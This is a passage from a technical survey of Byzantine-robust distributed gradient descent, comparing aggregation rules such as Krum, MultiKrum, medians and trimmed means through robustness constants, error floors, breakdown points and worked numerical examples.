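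After K further rounds, the convergence bound is of order 1/√(hK), where h is the number of honest machines, which matches the standard rate without attackers. "Exact convergence" here means there is no error floor. This guarantee is weaker than DRACO's exact recovery because the gradients in each round remain noisy.

The result assumes that all honest machines draw from the same distribution and form a connected network. It also assumes that each Byzantine machine draws all its data from some fixed wrong distribution, which is closer to data poisoning than to the usual attack model. A fully Byzantine machine could behave honestly during the one test and attack afterwards. SafeguardSGD checks the workers in every round, and in an experiment by Allen-Zhu and colleagues it quickly caught an attacker that had behaved honestly for the first half-epoch.

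## Bounded distance from the honest mean, and the error floor when data differ

Averaging a worker's gradients over many rounds removes noise, but not the effect of lasting differences between workers' data. If one hospital treats mostly elderly patients, its gradients deviate from the others' in much the same direction every round. An attacker can imitate this pattern, even if the server keeps a record of every round. The guarantees for this case allow some error to remain, but bound it. Here Q is the honest workers' average loss, so the true gradient ∇Q(x) is the mean of the honest workers' own gradients ∇Qᵢ(x).

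### One constant for each aggregation rule

Allouah and colleagues rate an aggregation rule by how far its output can be from the honest mean, relative to how much the honest vectors disagree. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any set S of n − f of them,

‖F(g₁, …, gₙ) − ḡ‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖², with the sum over S,

where ḡ is the average of the vectors in S. The quantity that κ multiplies is the spread of S, the average squared distance of its members from their mean. The inequality has to hold for every S because the server doesn't know which n − f workers are honest. It involves no probabilities, so a single proof covers every dataset and every attack.

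In the example with five workers and two parameters, the honest mean is (1, 2) and the spread of the honest vectors is 0.035. Krum returned (1.0, 2.1), whose squared distance from the honest mean is 0.01, or 0.29 times the spread. The ratio for the trimmed mean is 0.16. The constant κ must be at least as large as the largest ratio that any vectors could produce.

The conditions behind the two momentum theorems measured the disagreement more crudely, by the largest distance between two honest vectors. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* defines (f, λ)-resilient averaging, which allows an error of up to λ times that distance. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi's condition with the constant c is called agnostic robust aggregation. The spread of a set is half the average squared distance between its members, so it is at most half the largest squared distance. Every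 (f, κ)-robust rule therefore satisfies both older definitions, with λ = √(κ/2) and c = κn/(2f).

The difference is large when one honest worker sends an unusual vector. If 19 of 20 honest workers send the same vector and the other sends one at distance D from it, the spread is 0.0475D², while half the largest squared distance is 0.5D². The new analysis also gave better constants for the old definition. For the coordinate-wise median with 25 workers, f = 5 and many parameters, λ fell from 5.6 to 1.9, and it no longer grows with the number of workers.

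No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose that f = 5, and that 20 of 25 workers send 0 and five send 1. The honest workers may be the 20 that sent 0, in which case their spread is zero and the rule has to return exactly 0. But they may instead be the five that sent 1 and 15 of those that sent 0. Their mean is then 0.25 and their spread is 0.1875, so the output 0 has a squared error of 0.0625, a third of the spread. The same calculation with general n and f gives f/(n − 2f).

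A robust rule also loses accuracy when nobody attacks. If all 25 workers in this example are honest, the right answer is 0.2, but the rule still returns 0. The squared error is then a quarter of the spread. In general, it is f/(n − f) times the spread, a limit that Ruan and colleagues attribute to Yang and colleagues (2025).

### The smallest constant for Krum and MultiKrum

A rule that is (f, κ)-robust for one κ is also robust for every larger κ, so Bareilles and colleagues score a rule by the smallest κ that works, which they call its robustness coefficient κ*. This equals the largest possible ratio of squared error to spread. Any proof of robustness therefore gives an upper bound on κ*, and the ratio in any example gives a lower bound.

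Allouah and colleagues showed only that their constants have the right order of magnitude, although they described them as tight. For Krum with 25 workers and f = 5, their upper bound is 8 and their example gives a lower bound of 1. Bareilles and colleagues narrow this range slightly from both ends.

The upper bound has a short proof. Both papers use a version of Krum that scores each vector by its average squared distance to the n − f nearest vectors, counting itself. Write V for the spread of S. The average squared distance between members of S is 2V, so at least one of them scores no more than 2V, and neither does the vector x that Krum selects. At least n − 2f of x's nearest vectors belong to S. For each such vector y and any α > 0,

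‖x − ḡ‖² ≤ (1 + α)‖x − y‖² + (1 + 1/α)‖y − ḡ‖².

Averaging over these vectors y gives

κ* ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) · (2(1 + α) + 1 + 1/α).

Allouah and colleagues in effect chose α = 1, which makes the last factor 6. The best choice is α = 1/√2, which makes it 5.83. For 25 workers and f = 5, this lowers the bound from 8 to 7.8.

For the lower bound, let 13 workers send 0 and 12 send 1. Krum returns 0 because each 0 has one more exact copy than each 1. If the honest workers are the 12 that sent 1 and eight of those that sent 0, their mean is 0.6 and their spread is 0.24, so the ratio of squared error to spread is 0.36/0.24 = 1.5. Both kinds of median also return 0, so the same bound applies to them.

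Bareilles and colleagues also give the first proof that MultiKrum is (f, κ)-robust. MultiKrum averages the m vectors with the lowest scores, and practitioners generally prefer it to Krum. The proven bound on κ is lowest at m = n − f, where it is 4.4 for n = 25 workers and f = 5. When MultiKrum averages fewer than 13 vectors, the bound is no better than Krum's.

| Rule, n = 25 and f = 5 | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
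|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.5 | 7.8 |
| MultiKrum, averaging 20 vectors | 1.33 | 4.4 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 0.33 | 2.7 |
| Huber-type clipping | 0.33 | 1.0 |

Gaucher and colleagues analyse the last rule, which is related to centered clipping, for f below n/3. The ranges for Krum and MultiKrum overlap, so the bounds do not prove that MultiKrum is more robust than Krum for these numbers.

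The bound of 4.4 is also looser than necessary. With f = 0, MultiKrum is plain averaging and makes no error, but the formula still gives 1. The proof allows the deviations of all the selected honest vectors to add up in one direction. However, the deviations of all the honest vectors from their mean sum to zero, so the sum over the selected ones is no larger than the sum over the honest vectors left out, of which there are at most f. Using this fact, the argument gives about 2.6 for 25 workers and f = 5, and the bound shrinks to zero with f/n.

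### From one round to an error floor

The constant κ leads to a convergence theorem in a few lines. Suppose first that honest workers compute exact gradients of their own losses. Under (G, B)-heterogeneity, their spread is at most G² + B²‖∇Q(x)‖², so the aggregate R satisfies

‖R − ∇Q(x)‖² ≤ κG² + κB²‖∇Q(x)‖².

For step sizes γ ≤ 1/L, the descent inequality implies

Q(xₜ₊₁) ≤ Q(xₜ) − (γ/2)(‖∇Q(xₜ)‖² − ‖Rₜ − ∇Q(xₜ)‖²).

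A step therefore lowers the loss whenever the aggregate's error is shorter than the true gradient. Substituting the bound on the error and adding up T rounds gives

(1/T) Σₜ ‖∇Q(xₜ)‖² ≤ 2(Q(x₀) − Q*)/((1 − κB²)γT) + κG²/(1 − κB²),

provided that κB² is below 1. The first term vanishes as training continues and the second is an error floor.

Ruan and colleagues prove the version for stochastic gradients. Noise increases the expected spread of the honest vectors by up to σ², which gives the attackers more room. With step sizes proportional to 1/√T and ignoring constants, the bound becomes

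(Q(x₀) − Q* + σ²)/((1 − κB²)√T) + κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²).

If workers send momentum vectors, with 1 − β proportional to the step size, the noise contributes only to the vanishing term, and the error floor falls to κG²/(1 − κB²).

Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, the gap between the expected loss and its minimum shrinks at a rate of 1/T, down to a floor of order κG²/(μ(1 − κB²)) with momentum. This bound applies to the last round, so the server can return the final model.

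Without that condition, the bounds cover an average over all rounds, and the server still has to choose a model. When gradients are exact, Allouah and colleagues have it return the parameters at which the aggregate was shortest. A short aggregate implies a fairly small true gradient, because the two can't be far apart. For B = 0, the squared gradient norm at the returned parameters is at most

4κG² + 4L(Q(x₀) − Q*)/T

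in every run, not just on average.

To separate the effects of noise and heterogeneity, Ruan and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with 17 honest workers. In one test, the workers held very different mixes of digits but used batches of 64, so noise was low. All four robust rules did worse than averaging, and momentum made almost no difference. In another, the workers held similar data but used a single image per round. Momentum brought the robust rules from much worse than averaging to about as good. When workers had both different data and high noise, momentum helped under each of three attacks by four workers, but the rules still did worse than averaging the honest vectors. The researchers saw the same pattern with a larger network on CIFAR-10.

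### Treating attackers as inaccurate gradients

Gaucher and colleagues point out that the bound on ‖R − ∇Q‖² is the standard definition of an inexact gradient, with an absolute error of κG² and a relative error of κB². Any theorem about gradient descent with such errors therefore applies to gradient descent with Byzantine workers without a new proof, at least when honest workers compute exact gradients.

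When the loss is L-smooth and μ-strongly convex, ordinary gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to L/μ. Accelerated methods, which also use the previous steps, reduce this factor to √(L/μ), so if L/μ is 10,000, it falls from 10,000 to 100. Gaucher and colleagues prove that acceleration is possible with Byzantine workers and does not raise the order of the error floor. But it requires the relative error κB² to be at most of order √(μ/L), or 0.01 in this example, whereas gradient descent needs only κB² < 1. Earlier analyses of acceleration required 0.0001 or less.

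They also describe a method for servers that have their own loss function, with curvature close to that of Q. The method needs a number of rounds proportional to Δ/μ, where Δ measures the difference in curvature. If Δ is much smaller than L, this saves a lot of communication, although the server does more computation per update.

When few enough workers are Byzantine, the error floor that this reduction gives for gradient descent is within a constant factor of the best possible. Gaucher and colleagues find this surprising, since the server never uses the workers' identities. Knowing which worker sent each vector helps against noise, but when gradients are exact, the server can do nearly as well without that information.

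### What the lower bounds cover

Ruan and colleagues show that their floors cannot be improved in general, but the lower bounds do not apply to every rule. For any κ, G and B with κB² < 1, they construct one problem and one κ-robust rule for which the error stays on the order of κG²/(1 − κB²), with or without momentum. A similar construction without momentum gives an error on the order of κσ²/(1 − κB²).

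The idea works with a single parameter and no Byzantine workers. Let Q(x) = ½x², so the true gradient is x, and suppose the honest gradients have a spread of exactly G² + B²x². A perverse rule returns

R = x − √(κ(G² + B²x²)),

which is as far below the honest mean as κ allows. Training stops where R = 0, and there x² = κG²/(1 − κB²), exactly the floor in the upper bound. If κB² is 1 or more, R is negative for every x and the parameter grows without limit.

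The construction uses a rule no one would choose. It proves that κ alone cannot give a better theorem, but the median or MultiKrum might still do better than their constants suggest. Ruan and colleagues tested a rule of this kind with κ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The final error rose with B², and a larger κ reduced the range of B² that training could tolerate. These results confirm the algebra but are not evidence about the rules people actually use.

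Gaucher and colleagues cite a 2023 theorem that does cover every algorithm, including those that remember past gradients. For some quadratic losses, the squared gradient norm at the returned parameters is at least

(G²/4) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f).

If a rule achieved the smallest possible constant, κ = f/(n − 2f), the floor κG²/(1 − κB²) would equal this expression without the factor 1/4. The smaller a rule's κ, the closer the general theorem's guarantee is to the best possible for any algorithm.

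### The breakdown point

The lower bound becomes infinite when f/n reaches the breakdown point, 1/(2 + B²), beyond which no algorithm can guarantee a finite error. The breakdown point is one half, the usual limit, when B = 0, and heterogeneity with B > 0 lowers it.

For example, suppose that 15 of 25 workers have flat losses, five have the loss ½(x − 100)² and five have ½(x + 100)². If the workers with ½(x + 100)² are Byzantine, the honest average loss is (x − 100)²/8, with its minimum at 100. If the workers with ½(x − 100)² are Byzantine instead, the minimum is at −100. The server receives the same losses in both cases, and replacing 100 with larger numbers increases the possible error without bound. The honest gradients satisfy (G, B)-heterogeneity with G = 0 and B² = 3, so the breakdown point is 5/25.

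For strongly convex problems, B² can be as large as 2(L/μ − 1). If L/μ = 100, that is 198, which gives a breakdown point of one worker in 200. Since this is an upper bound, B² may be much smaller on real data.

The guarantees for known rules stop well short of the breakdown point. Suppose half the workers send a zero gradient and half send twice the true one, so that B = 1. The breakdown point is one third, so a method might tolerate up to eight Byzantine workers out of 25. But for MultiKrum with f = 5, κB² is 4.4, and the convergence theorem gives no bound. With that κ, the theorem applies only if B is below about 0.48.

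A sharper proof would not make MultiKrum satisfy the theorem's condition in this case, because its κ* is at least 1.33. The same is true of Krum and both kinds of median, whose κ* values are also too large. The trimmed mean's bound of 2.7 is too large as well, though a better analysis might bring it below 1. Huber-type clipping has a bound of exactly 1, which narrowly fails the condition. The published bound for MultiKrum is at least 1 for every n and f, so it never satisfies the condition at B = 1. The sharper argument, which uses the fact that the honest deviations sum to zero, brings MultiKrum's constant below 1 when one or two of 25 workers are Byzantine.

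The theorem's silence does not mean that training will fail. It means only that κ and B are not enough to rule failure out.

### Letting workers differ

Letting workers with different data use partly different models can lower the error floor. With a single shared model, the heterogeneity error remains even if every worker has unlimited data. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* gives each worker its own final layer, fitted to that worker's data, and trains only the layers below it jointly. The server applies a robust rule to the gradients of the shared layers.

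This removes the persistent heterogeneity term if some choice of shared layers, combined with a suitable final layer for each worker, fits everyone's data up to random noise. The error that remains for the shared layers' gradient is of order

κ(d₁/(hm) + d₂/m) · s²,

where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of parameters in the shared layers and in a worker's final layer, m is the number of examples per worker and s² is the noise in the labels. More data per worker therefore reduces it. The assumption fails if workers need different features as well as different final layers, and an honest worker's final layer still depends on shared layers that attackers may have influenced.

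### Mixing and bucketing

Another option is to lower κ. Allouah and colleagues propose nearest-neighbour mixing, in which the server replaces each vector with the average of the n − f vectors nearest to it, counting the vector itself, before applying any robust rule.

In the five-worker example, the four nearest vectors to any honest vector are the four honest ones. Mixing therefore replaces each of them with their mean, (1, 2), and Krum or the median returns that mean exactly. Attack vectors close to the honest ones remain in some of the averages, but their influence is limited because the neighbourhoods of two honest vectors share at least n − 2f members, so their averages cannot differ much.

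After mixing, the honest vectors' average squared distance from the original honest mean is at most 8f/(n − f) times the original spread. If the rule that follows has constant κ, the combination has a constant of at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

With 1,000 workers and f = 10, mixing lowers Krum's bound from 5.9 to 0.56. More generally, it gives any rule with a bounded κ a constant of order f/n, the best possible order. Mixing takes computing time that grows with n², as Krum does.

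The bound can improve a constant only when fewer than one-ninth of the workers are Byzantine (f < n/9). With 25 workers and f = 5, it equals 2(κ + 1), so Krum's proven constant rises from 7.8 to about 17.5.

Bucketing, an earlier method by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, averages vectors within groups as Chen, Su and Xu's method does, but the server forms the groups at random and can apply any robust rule to their averages. Groups with no Byzantine vectors must again outnumber the rest, so with 25 workers and f = 5, a group can hold at most two vectors.

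Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing reduces the spread only on average over the random divisions. In any particular round, the reduction may be smaller, even if honest workers compute exact gradients. Mixing does not use random divisions, so its bound holds in every round.

### Whether κ predicts performance

The experiments of Allouah and colleagues support mixing much more strongly than the theory does. They used momentum to train a network on handwritten digits with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, that had very different mixes of digits. They tried five attacks, including the small repeated bias, the reversal from *Fall of Empires*, wrong labels and copying an honest worker. Without attackers, training by averaging reached 98.0% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy under whichever attack did the most damage, next to the best proven bound on κ for these values of n and f.

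| Rule | Bound on κ, alone | Bound on κ, with mixing | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, with bucketing | Accuracy, with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 8.4 | 23 | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 8.3 | 23 | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 8.3 | 23 | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 3.9 | 12 | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing raised the worst accuracy of every rule, although it made every bound about three times as large. The trimmed mean has a much better bound than the geometric median, but the geometric median did twice as well in the test when neither used mixing.

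Mixing did not help against every attack. Against the small repeated bias, the geometric median reached 92.0% accuracy alone and 81.3% with mixing. But without mixing, each rule suffered far more harm from at least one attack. On CIFAR-10, with two attackers among 17 workers and moderately different data, the small repeated bias kept bucketing with either kind of median close to 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing, while mixing did much better.

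These figures come from the paper that proposed mixing and give the highest test accuracy reached at any point in each run on digits. The final models may have been less accurate, and an operator whose server was under attack would not know when to stop training.

Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case analysis misses some of the benefit of mixing. The trimmed mean already has a constant of the best possible order without mixing, so the theory does not predict a large improvement. They suggest that an average-case analysis might explain the benefit that theirs misses.

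A simple calculation supports this. Suppose 25 honest workers send vectors whose noise is independent and spread over many parameters. Krum returns one of these vectors, and its squared distance from the mean is about equal to the spread. After mixing with f = 5, each vector is an average of 20 of the 25, and its squared distance from the mean is about 1% of the spread. The examples that determine κ instead place all the vectors at two or three points on a line.

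The mismatch might also come from the proofs rather than from κ* itself. All the constants in the table are upper bounds, and Bareilles and colleagues list κ* for the trimmed mean and both kinds of median as open problems. If the true values are much smaller with mixing than without it, κ* could still rank the methods correctly. An average-case analysis also cannot replace a worst-case one for security, because an attacker can search for the arrangement of vectors that does the most harm, and five known attacks may not include it.

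## Which guarantee implies which

κ connects the definitions, although it predicts test accuracy poorly. A bound on the aggregate's distance from the honest mean implies that the aggregate aligns with the true gradient when that gradient is large enough, so the bound does not guarantee alignment near a stationary point. The table compares the main guarantees. Times are for the server, per round unless stated otherwise, and omit constants.

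| Guarantee | Object guaranteed | Assumptions | Tolerated f | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recovery (DRACO) | Gradient of the whole batch, every round | Server assigns the data; honest copies match exactly | 2f + 1 ≤ n | 2f + 1 copies of each gradient; time nd |
| (f, κ)-robustness | Distance of the aggregate from the honest mean, every round | None about the vectors | f < n/2 | nd for the median, n²d for Krum |
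| Closeness in each coordinate (Bulyan) | Every coordinate of the aggregate, on average | Same distribution; noise spread evenly | n ≥ 4f + 3 | n²d |
| (α, f)-resilience (Krum) | Expected direction and moments of the aggregate | Same distribution; ησ < ‖g‖ | 2f + 2 < n | n²(d + log n) |
| Non-negative inner product | Expected direction only | For the median and Krum, a gradient large relative to the noise | Depends on the rule | That of the rule |
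| Convergence in the limit (Krum) | True gradient after infinitely many rounds | Noise vanishes at stationary points | 2f + 2 < n | n²(d + log n) |
| Error floor (robust rule with momentum) | Average squared gradient norm over the run | Smooth loss; (G, B)-heterogeneity; κB² < 1 | At most f < n/(2 + B²) | That of the rule |
| No error floor (SafeguardSGD) | Gradient norm in a constant share of rounds | Same distribution; bounded noise; attackers stay on the same machines | f < n/2 | A running sum for every worker |
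| Exact fault tolerance | Final model | 2f-redundancy | f < n/2 | Search that grows exponentially with n |

### Five numbers under every definition

In the median example of Xie and colleagues, the honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and the attackers send −4 and −2. The server gets −0.1, while the honest mean is 0.1. The squared error is 0.04, which is 1.5 times the honest spread of 0.08/3. Allouah and colleagues proved that no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 2 for n = 5 and f = 2. The median's error here is therefore smaller than even the best possible κ would allow, although the median and the honest mean have opposite signs.

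The same output passes some of the other tests and fails the rest:

- It is as close as possible to an honest value, because it is one. Closeness in each coordinate therefore does not guarantee the right sign.
- Its error of 0.2 is half the largest distance between two honest values. Resilient averaging with λ = 1, which follows from κ = 2, allows twice as much.
- It is not the honest mean, so the server has not recovered the gradient exactly.
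- Both inner-product conditions concern averages over random draws. Suppose each honest worker sends −0.1, 0.1 or 0.3 with equal probability, and the attackers always send −4 and −2. The median is then the smallest of three draws, with expectation −0.033, while the true gradient is 0.1. The inner product is negative, which violates both the non-negative condition and (α, f)-resilience.

A better rule could not reliably avoid the wrong sign, because the server receives five numbers and any three of them might be the honest ones. Of the ten possible trios, nine include −4 or −2 and have a negative mean.

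To see what this does to training, let the honest losses be ½(x − 0.2)², ½x² and ½(x + 0.2)². At x = 0.1, their exact gradients are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The average loss has gradient x and is lowest at x = 0. If the attackers always send values below the honest ones, the median is x − 0.2. Above x = 0.2 the median is positive, so training moves x down. Between 0 and 0.2 the median is negative although the true gradient is positive, so training moves x back up, away from the minimum. Training therefore settles at x = 0.2, where the squared gradient is 0.04, again 1.5 times the spread.

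### Why the two thresholds coincide

For any aggregate R and true gradient ∇Q,

2⟨R, ∇Q⟩ = ‖∇Q‖² + ‖R‖² − ‖R − ∇Q‖².

The inner product is therefore positive whenever the aggregate's error is shorter than the true gradient. The same comparison determines whether the descent inequality guarantees a lower loss after a step of size γ ≤ 1/L. If honest workers send full gradients, (f, κ)-robustness and (G, B)-heterogeneity limit the squared error to κG² + κB²‖∇Q‖². With κB² < 1, this is below ‖∇Q‖² exactly when

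‖∇Q‖² > κG²/(1 − κB²).

The right-hand side is the error floor from the convergence theorem. The region around the stationary points where the update may point the wrong way is therefore the same region where training may stop improving.

For example, let Q(x) = ½x², κ = 0.5, G = 1 and B² = 0.5, and suppose a rule underestimates the gradient by as much as κ allows. The floor is 0.67, which corresponds to x = 0.82. At x = 2 the aggregate is 0.78, which has the same sign as the true gradient. At x = 0.5 it is −0.25, so a descent step increases the loss. A rule with the same κ but a smaller error at x = 0.5 might still give the right sign there, since the bound only permits a reversal.

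Outside the region, the argument also gives an angle for part (i) of (α, f)-resilience, the bound on the inner product:

sin α = √(κ(G²/‖∇Q‖² + B²)).

Far from any stationary point, sin α approaches √κ · B, not zero. If κB² is 1 or more, the bound does not guarantee the right direction, however far the iterate is from a stationary point.

For stochastic gradients, the lemma Ruan and colleagues use to bound one step gives the matching threshold only as the step size γ approaches zero. With γ = 0.1/L, their theorem already requires κB² < 0.5.

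### Noise instead of different data

Now suppose that all honest workers have the same loss and their vectors differ only because of noise. The honest mean ḡ has expectation g, so the aggregate's bias E[R] − g equals E[R − ḡ]. The squared length of this bias is at most E‖R − ḡ‖², which is at most κ times the expected spread, and the expected spread is below σ². By the argument of Blanchard and colleagues about distance and direction, the expected aggregate has a positive inner product with g whenever

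√κ · σ < ‖g‖,

with sin α = √κ · σ/‖g‖. The length of the aggregate is at most that of the honest mean plus √κ times the square root of the spread, which gives the moment bounds in part (ii). So (f, κ)-robustness implies (α, f)-resilience wherever this condition holds. Bareilles and colleagues mention the implication without the condition, but near a stationary point it fails.

For Krum, √κ turns out to be much smaller than η. The proof that Bareilles and colleagues give covers a version of Krum that discards f vectors when scoring instead of f + 1. Adapted to the original version, it gives

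κ ≤ 5.83 · (n − f)/(n − 2f − 1).

With 25 workers, √κ is at most 2.6 for f = 2 and 6.4 for f = 11, while η is 7.7 and 58.6, or slightly more after the correction to the original proof. When the true gradient is as large as the noise in one example's gradient, using √κ instead of η reduces the batch size each worker needs from about 60 examples to 7 for f = 2, and from about 3,400 to 41 for f = 11.

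This answers the question Blanchard and colleagues left open of whether a factor smaller than η would be enough. It also narrows the gap between Krum's guarantee and the known attacks. For f = 11, the reversal attack works when ‖g‖ is below about 3σ, and the guarantee now starts at 6.4σ instead of about 60σ.

When the workers' data differ and their gradients are noisy, the two kinds of spread add up, and the threshold for the squared gradient norm becomes κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²). This again matches the error floor without momentum. Momentum reduces only the part of the threshold due to σ².

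### Going the other way

(α, f)-resilience does not imply (f, κ)-robustness for any κ. Suppose the server doubles Krum's output. The inner product with the true gradient doubles and the moments grow by constant factors, so the rule is still (α, f)-resilient wherever Krum is. But if every honest worker sends the same non-zero vector v, the doubled rule outputs 2v. The error is positive although the spread is zero, so no κ satisfies the robustness bound. The server could undo the doubling by halving its step size, so this failure is harmless in practice.

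Resilient averaging, which measures disagreement by the largest distance between two honest vectors, implies (f, κ)-robustness, but with a much larger constant. The squared distance between two honest vectors is at most 2(n − f) times the spread, with equality when the two vectors are opposites and all the others are zero. A rule with constant λ therefore has κ ≤ 2(n − f)λ². In the other direction, (f, κ)-robustness implies resilient averaging with λ² = κ/2, so going from κ to λ and back multiplies κ by n − f, the number of honest workers.

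A bound on the total error only weakly limits the error in any single coordinate. Krum is (f, κ)-robust, but the one-coordinate attack can put almost all of the permitted error into one parameter. Coordinate-wise rules avoid this problem. For the median, the κ bound holds separately at each coordinate, so if the noise is spread evenly, the error in each coordinate is of order σ/√d. The coordinate-wise median therefore meets the formal closeness condition of strong resilience for any f below n/2, whereas Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3.

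### When honest vectors are identical

If all n − f honest workers send the same vector v, any (f, κ)-robust rule returns exactly v, whatever its κ and whatever the attackers send. The honest vectors then have zero spread and mean v, so the definition of (f, κ)-robustness requires the squared distance from the output R to v to be at most κ · 0, which gives R = v.

Replication is designed to create this situation. Chen and colleagues take a majority vote within each group of 2f + 1 workers that compute the same gradients, but the median or the geometric median would also recover the sum exactly. For such a group, κ is at least f, which is very poor, but this does not matter because κ is multiplied by zero.

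The lower bound does not apply to replication because its proof requires that honest workers can send different gradients, and honest copies of one gradient are identical. Bareilles and colleagues exclude identical honest vectors from their definition of κ* as a case of little interest, since any reasonable rule would return the common value, but this is the only case that occurs in DRACO.

The server can then average the recovered gradients as in ordinary training. Exact recovery therefore implies (α, f)-resilience with α = 0 wherever the true gradient is not zero. It does not imply (f, κ)-robustness, which must hold for all inputs, including honest vectors that differ. In the rounding example, the one-pass vote returned −100 when given honest copies of 7.0000001, 7.0000002 and 7.0000003 followed by two copies of −100. The honest spread can be arbitrarily small while the error stays near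 107, so no κ is large enough.

The median of these five numbers is 7.0000001. Its squared error is 1.5 times the spread, the same ratio as in the example from *Fall of Empires*, because both examples have three evenly spaced honest values and two attackers' values below them. Here the error is harmless because the gradient is about 70 million times as large as the difference between honest workers' values. Replacing the vote with the median would make DRACO tolerate rounding, but would introduce a tiny error where there was none.

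### Good steps and good runs

A non-negative inner product with the true gradient in every round does not imply convergence, because an update at a right angle to the gradient meets this condition but can raise the loss. If Q(x) = ½‖x‖² and an aggregation rule always returns the true gradient rotated by 90 degrees, each step multiplies the loss by 1 + γ². With the step sizes γₜ = 1/t, which Krum's theorem allows, the loss rises at every step toward about 3.7 times its starting value.

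Requiring a strictly positive inner product is not enough either. Suppose the aggregate in round t is the true gradient divided by t, and let Q(x) = ½x². Every update then points toward the minimum. With γₜ = 1/t starting at t = 2, each step multiplies x by 1 − 1/t², and the product of these factors converges to ½, so x converges to half its starting value instead of to the minimum at 0. (α, f)-resilience with a fixed α excludes this case because it requires the inner product to be at least a fixed fraction of ‖∇Q‖².

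Conversely, SGD can converge even when some updates point the wrong way. If the server reverses one update in ten on the same loss, with γ = 0.1, ten rounds multiply x by 0.9⁹ · 1.1, or about 0.43, so x still converges to zero. The accumulated tests of Alistarh and colleagues rely on the same fact, because they limit the harm an attacker can do over the whole run rather than in each round.

A convergence bound for a training run does not require (f, κ)-robustness either. Ruan and colleagues note that the κ framework does not cover methods that score workers on the server's own data. One such method, Zeno, is designed to work even when most workers are Byzantine, whereas no rule can be (f, κ)-robust when f ≥ n/2.

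A bound in expectation does not guarantee the same result in every run. Allouah and colleagues' theorem for momentum, unlike their bound for full gradients, limits only the expected squared gradient norm of the returned model. A particular run can still exceed ten times that bound, though by Markov's inequality the probability is at most one in ten. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether momentum allows a convergence rate that holds with probability one.

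### Exact minimisers without exact gradients

Suppose again that two honest workers have the losses ½x² and (3/2)x², whose mean gradient is 2x, and that a third worker is Byzantine. If the attacker sends 0, the median is x, half the correct value. Whatever the attacker sends, the median lies between x and 3x. With a step size of ½, each round therefore at least halves the distance to the minimum, so training converges to exactly 0, even if the median never equals the correct gradient along the way.

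This works because the honest workers share a minimiser, where their gradients agree. The same happens whenever the losses are convex and satisfy 2f-redundancy, provided they are also well behaved. Suppose each honest loss is L-smooth and their average is μ-strongly convex, and let x* be the shared minimiser. Smoothness implies

‖∇Qᵢ(x)‖² ≤ 2L(Qᵢ(x) − Qᵢ(x*)).

Averaging over the honest workers and using strong convexity, the mean squared gradient norm is at most (L/μ)‖∇Q(x)‖². Subtracting ‖∇Q(x)‖² leaves the spread, so the losses satisfy (G, B)-heterogeneity with G = 0 and B² = L/μ − 1. If κB² < 1, there is no error floor, and with full gradients and γ = 1/L each round multiplies the gap Q(x) − Q* by at most

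1 − (μ/L)(1 − κB²).

For the trimmed mean with 25 workers and f = 2, Allouah and colleagues' bound on κ is 0.63. If L = 2μ, each round then removes at least 19% of the gap, compared with 50% without attackers. The condition for this guarantee does not depend on the number of parameters, unlike the one Liu and colleagues need for the trimmed mean, but it becomes hard to meet as L/μ grows.

Exact recovery does not imply exact fault tolerance in Gupta and Vaidya's sense, because the objectives differ. Suppose three workers compute the gradient of x² and three others that of (x − 1)², with one Byzantine worker in the first group. DRACO recovers the gradient of the whole batch, which leads to x = 0.5. The honest workers' total loss is 2x² + 3(x − 1)², which has its minimum at x = 0.6. Here 0.5 is the more sensible answer, since the weights 2 and 3 depend only on which worker is Byzantine.

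### A small gradient at a bad model

When the loss is not convex, none of these guarantees ensures that training ends at a good stationary point. Take

Q(x) = x⁴/4 + x³/3 − x²,

which has a minimum of −2.67 at x = −2 and a much worse one of −0.42 at x = 1. Starting from x = −0.1 with γ = 0.1, gradient descent reaches −2. If attackers make the first aggregate −2 and then behave honestly forever, the first step takes x to 0.1 and training converges to 1. The gradient goes to zero, as a convergence theorem promises, and all but one of the updates were correct.

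Exact recovery would have prevented that first step, so training from x = −0.1 would have reached the better minimum. But exact recovery only reproduces attack-free training, which leads to the worse minimum when it starts from x = 0.1.
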